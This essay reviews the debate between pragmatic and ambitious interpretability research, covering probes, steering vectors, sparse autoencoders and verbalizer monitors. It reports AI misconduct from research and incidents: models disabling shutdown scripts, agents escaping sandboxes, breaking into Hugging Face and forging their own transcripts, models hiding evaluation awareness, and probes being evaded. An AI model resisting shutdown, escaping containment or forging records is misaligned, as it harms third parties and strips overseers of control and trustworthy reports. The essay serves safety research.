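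The team was disappointed by the progress so far, including its own. Feature dictionaries leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing. Larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so the error isn't just noise from superposition. Self-repair, as when GPT-2's backup heads take over from ablated ones, makes causal experiments hard to interpret. Models designed to be readable are still too expensive to build at the frontier. The behaviours that matter most for safety now also unfold over long runs. An attribution graph explains one token, while an agent may write tens of thousands, each sampled partly at random and interleaved with tool output.

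The team thinks a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Successful studies have explained parts of the clear structure. The team is willing to ignore the rest or bound its effect.

It also found that simple methods often work. In one investigation, Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that the machine would shut down before it had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the prompt said "please let us shut you down". The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took precedence, the model always complied. They reached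 this explanation without examining any activations, but it may not extend to other models, since the group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

The team's main recommendation is to measure progress on proxy tasks, concrete problems that stand in for the ones researchers will face with future models. One such task is to find a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. Nanda's group spent the first half of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity in SAEs, but learned little about whether SAEs were useful. The group learned much more when it compared SAEs with linear probes on detecting harmful requests. Proxy tasks can also mislead, since a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss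 strategic deception.

None of this shows that complete reverse-engineering is impossible, and the team said it could not rule out success with more time. The team was arguing about where an additional researcher would do the most good, given what it sees as a serious possibility of human-level AI within two to five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on the pragmatic approach.

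### The defence of the ambitious aim

Four days later Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, replied in the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that circuits had been getting simpler and more faithful, and compared full understanding to a debugger. A programmer who adds print statements learns a little from each run, but with a debugger can find several wrong assumptions at once.

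Richard Ngo, commenting on Google DeepMind's post, objected to choosing research by its expected payoff. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team accepted that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and said its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But the team thinks the field already does too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most.

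*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically to the use of baselines. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, and studies that do this must compete with methods that don't. This favors work that beats the baseline, which may not be the work that increases understanding.

I think the comparison with baselines is fair for explaining why a current model did a particular thing. If reading the model's reasoning gives the right answer, a harder method adds nothing. The comparison is less fair to methods meant for cases where the reasoning is missing or false, because today's test problems include few such cases. How much this matters depends on how long written reasoning stays informative.

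### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's team had made a similar change over the past year. The team had focused mainly on a long-term programme to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. That programme produced the large dictionaries and attribution graphs. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

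Written reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The method that worked on Gemini's resistance to shutdown may therefore work less well on newer models. This strengthens the case for reading activations, though a monitor can do that without a complete explanation of the network.

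Another reason is that Claude and other models have misbehaved outside staged tests, attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and which parts of its context drove the decision. The team also wants to predict what training will do, because alignment training, Lindsey writes, "often generalizes poorly".

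An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what investigators lack without interpretability tools. Agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the inquiry by METR and the safety group Redwood Research, whose staff spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched how to forge their own transcripts, and METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model, and METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

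The same incident also supports the pragmatic view. OpenAI concluded that its monitor for written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Reading activations might have helped explain the agents' behaviour, but on OpenAI's account a simpler method would have been enough to detect it.

### Results, and how much architecture they required

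The best-known safety result from a model's internals required very little knowledge of the architecture. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic put the model in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misaligned actions. It took none, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. The researchers therefore looked for directions that represented this suspicion. In the simplest version, they subtracted the activation for "The following is a fictional scenario" from the one for "The following is a real scenario" and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream:

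$$v=h_{\text{real}}-h_{\text{fictional}},\qquad x\leftarrow x+\alpha v.$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sentences have in common. Ignoring normalisation, a later component that reads direction $r$ then receives an extra $\alpha\,v\cdot r$. This relies on only one fact about transformers, that later layers read from a running sum.

With steering, the model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it took misaligned actions in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though most settings gave between 0 and 5%. Henry cites Anthropic's system card, which reports that steering along random directions had neither effect and that the previous model's rate was about 11%. The original result of zero cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so only the higher rates under steering clearly differ from it. The random directions show that the change did not come from disturbing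 the model in general, but they don't rule out that the vector also contained something that promotes misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team raised this possibility but thought it unlikely.

SAE features did no better than these vectors. Nanda (2025) concluded in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the search for near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result.

Other methods need more knowledge of the architecture:

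| Method | What the researcher must know | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Gemma 2 9B | Where to read the residual stream | Ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with probability 0.999 | Better than classifiers built from SAE features |
| Steering vector, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | That later layers read what one adds to the stream | Misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | No such effect from random directions |
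| Single neurons as detectors | How an MLP writes to the stream, and how that affects the output | Generally found harmful text better than keyword search | Usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Attribution graphs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Every nonlinear step in the network | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | The researchers' own judgement |
| Editing one piece of a weight matrix, small model | How every matrix splits into pieces | A predictable change to emoticons | Fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects |

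The methods that require the least knowledge have the best-measured results, which favours the pragmatic position. But the probe and the steering vector both started from a concept researchers could already describe. Shone and Dunlap selected the neuron detectors without any training, so researchers can use them before anyone has collected labelled examples.

Even the simplest methods require someone to understand the architecture first. In a model with four residual streams, such as DeepSeek-V4, a researcher must decide which stream to probe or steer, and could miss the concept they are studying if they choose poorly.

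Simple detectors may also fail against a model that has learned to avoid them. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. They needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. An outside user would normally have neither, but a developer could accidentally cause the same failure by training a model against its own monitor.

### Models that describe activations in words

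A monitor that outputs sentences could report things its designers had not listed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ from the residual stream and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation:

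$$h\;\longrightarrow\;\text{description}\;\longrightarrow\;\hat h,\qquad\text{with }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2\text{ as small as possible.}$$

This method compresses an activation into a paragraph, whereas a sparse autoencoder compresses it into a short list of active features. Words are discrete, so the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through them in the usual way to train the verbalizer. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The method requires no theory of features and little knowledge of the architecture beyond where to read the residual stream.

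The descriptions became more informative during training in Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They included user traits that the model could infer from context, such as occupation. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts.

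They also tested the method on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Working without that data matters because, in an earlier exercise of this kind, the investigators had a dataset that contained the suspicious training documents, and Google DeepMind's team pointed out that some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

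However, the training objective does not reward truth. Suppose the verbalizer writes that the user is a nurse in Leeds, when the activation represents only that the user is a nurse. The correct half of the sentence can make the reconstruction accurate, and the invented half adds little error if the reconstructor has learned to ignore it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the verbalizer can hallucinate the thoughts one wants to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement. This is tolerable in an investigation, where a researcher can check each claim by other means, but an automatic alarm would need a known error rate.

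### What a complete account would still lack

Published lists of open problems contain several that better reverse-engineering alone would not solve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), by researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, includes automation, monitoring and auditing. Researchers have since made progress on all three. The November 2026 list by Barez and colleagues still begins with the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary.

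Barez and colleagues also list the gap between interpretation and truth, since a description that passes every test may be only one of many that do. They rightly treat the relation between understanding and alignment as a separate problem. Even if researchers knew every step that leads a model to withhold information from a user, they would still have to judge whether it was being deceptive or discreet, because the weights do not contain a definition of either.

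The network is only part of an agent, whose behaviour over a day's work also depends on sampled tokens, the tools it calls and what other people or agents write back. An explanation of the weights would describe how the model responds to any given text, but not which texts it will receive. Showing that an agent never deletes a company's backups would also require covering every situation its earlier actions could create.

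The list also includes transfer to other architectures. Much of a complete account of one transformer might have to be redone for a model with linear attention. Barez and colleagues also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. Both camps face this risk, since a developer can release a model too early because of either a convincing circuit diagram or a probe with a high score.

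### Whether AI agents change the cost

Much of the case against complete explanations is that they would take a few dozen people too long. This matters less if AI agents can do the work. Cammarata's audit covered a model with about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles. If labelling a pole took one minute, one agent would need about six years to label all 3.2 million, and a thousand agents would need about two days.

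AI agents already do well at related kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. For each attempt, an agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the benchmark scores to improve its next attempt. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

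Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where people have to judge success, because people's flawed judgement lets errors through. Explaining a network is closer to a task of that kind. An agent told to maximise a faithfulness score could find a circuit that exploits the choice of ablation, or a map so flexible that it fits a random network as well as the trained one. Agents would produce such explanations faster than people could check them.

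Current models also judge some of the evidence poorly, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when ranking similar-looking features. An agent can avoid this problem by running the intervention, which takes little compute for one feature and one prompt. But labels and single interventions do not explain how the parts work together. Even the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues studied appeared to have tens of millions of useful virtual weights.

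Using AI agents weakens the objection that reverse-engineering takes too long, but it doesn't settle what the agents should optimise. One possible target is a proof of a model's accuracy, which an agent could not fake because a program can check it. However, Gross and colleagues had such proofs only for one-layer attention-only models.
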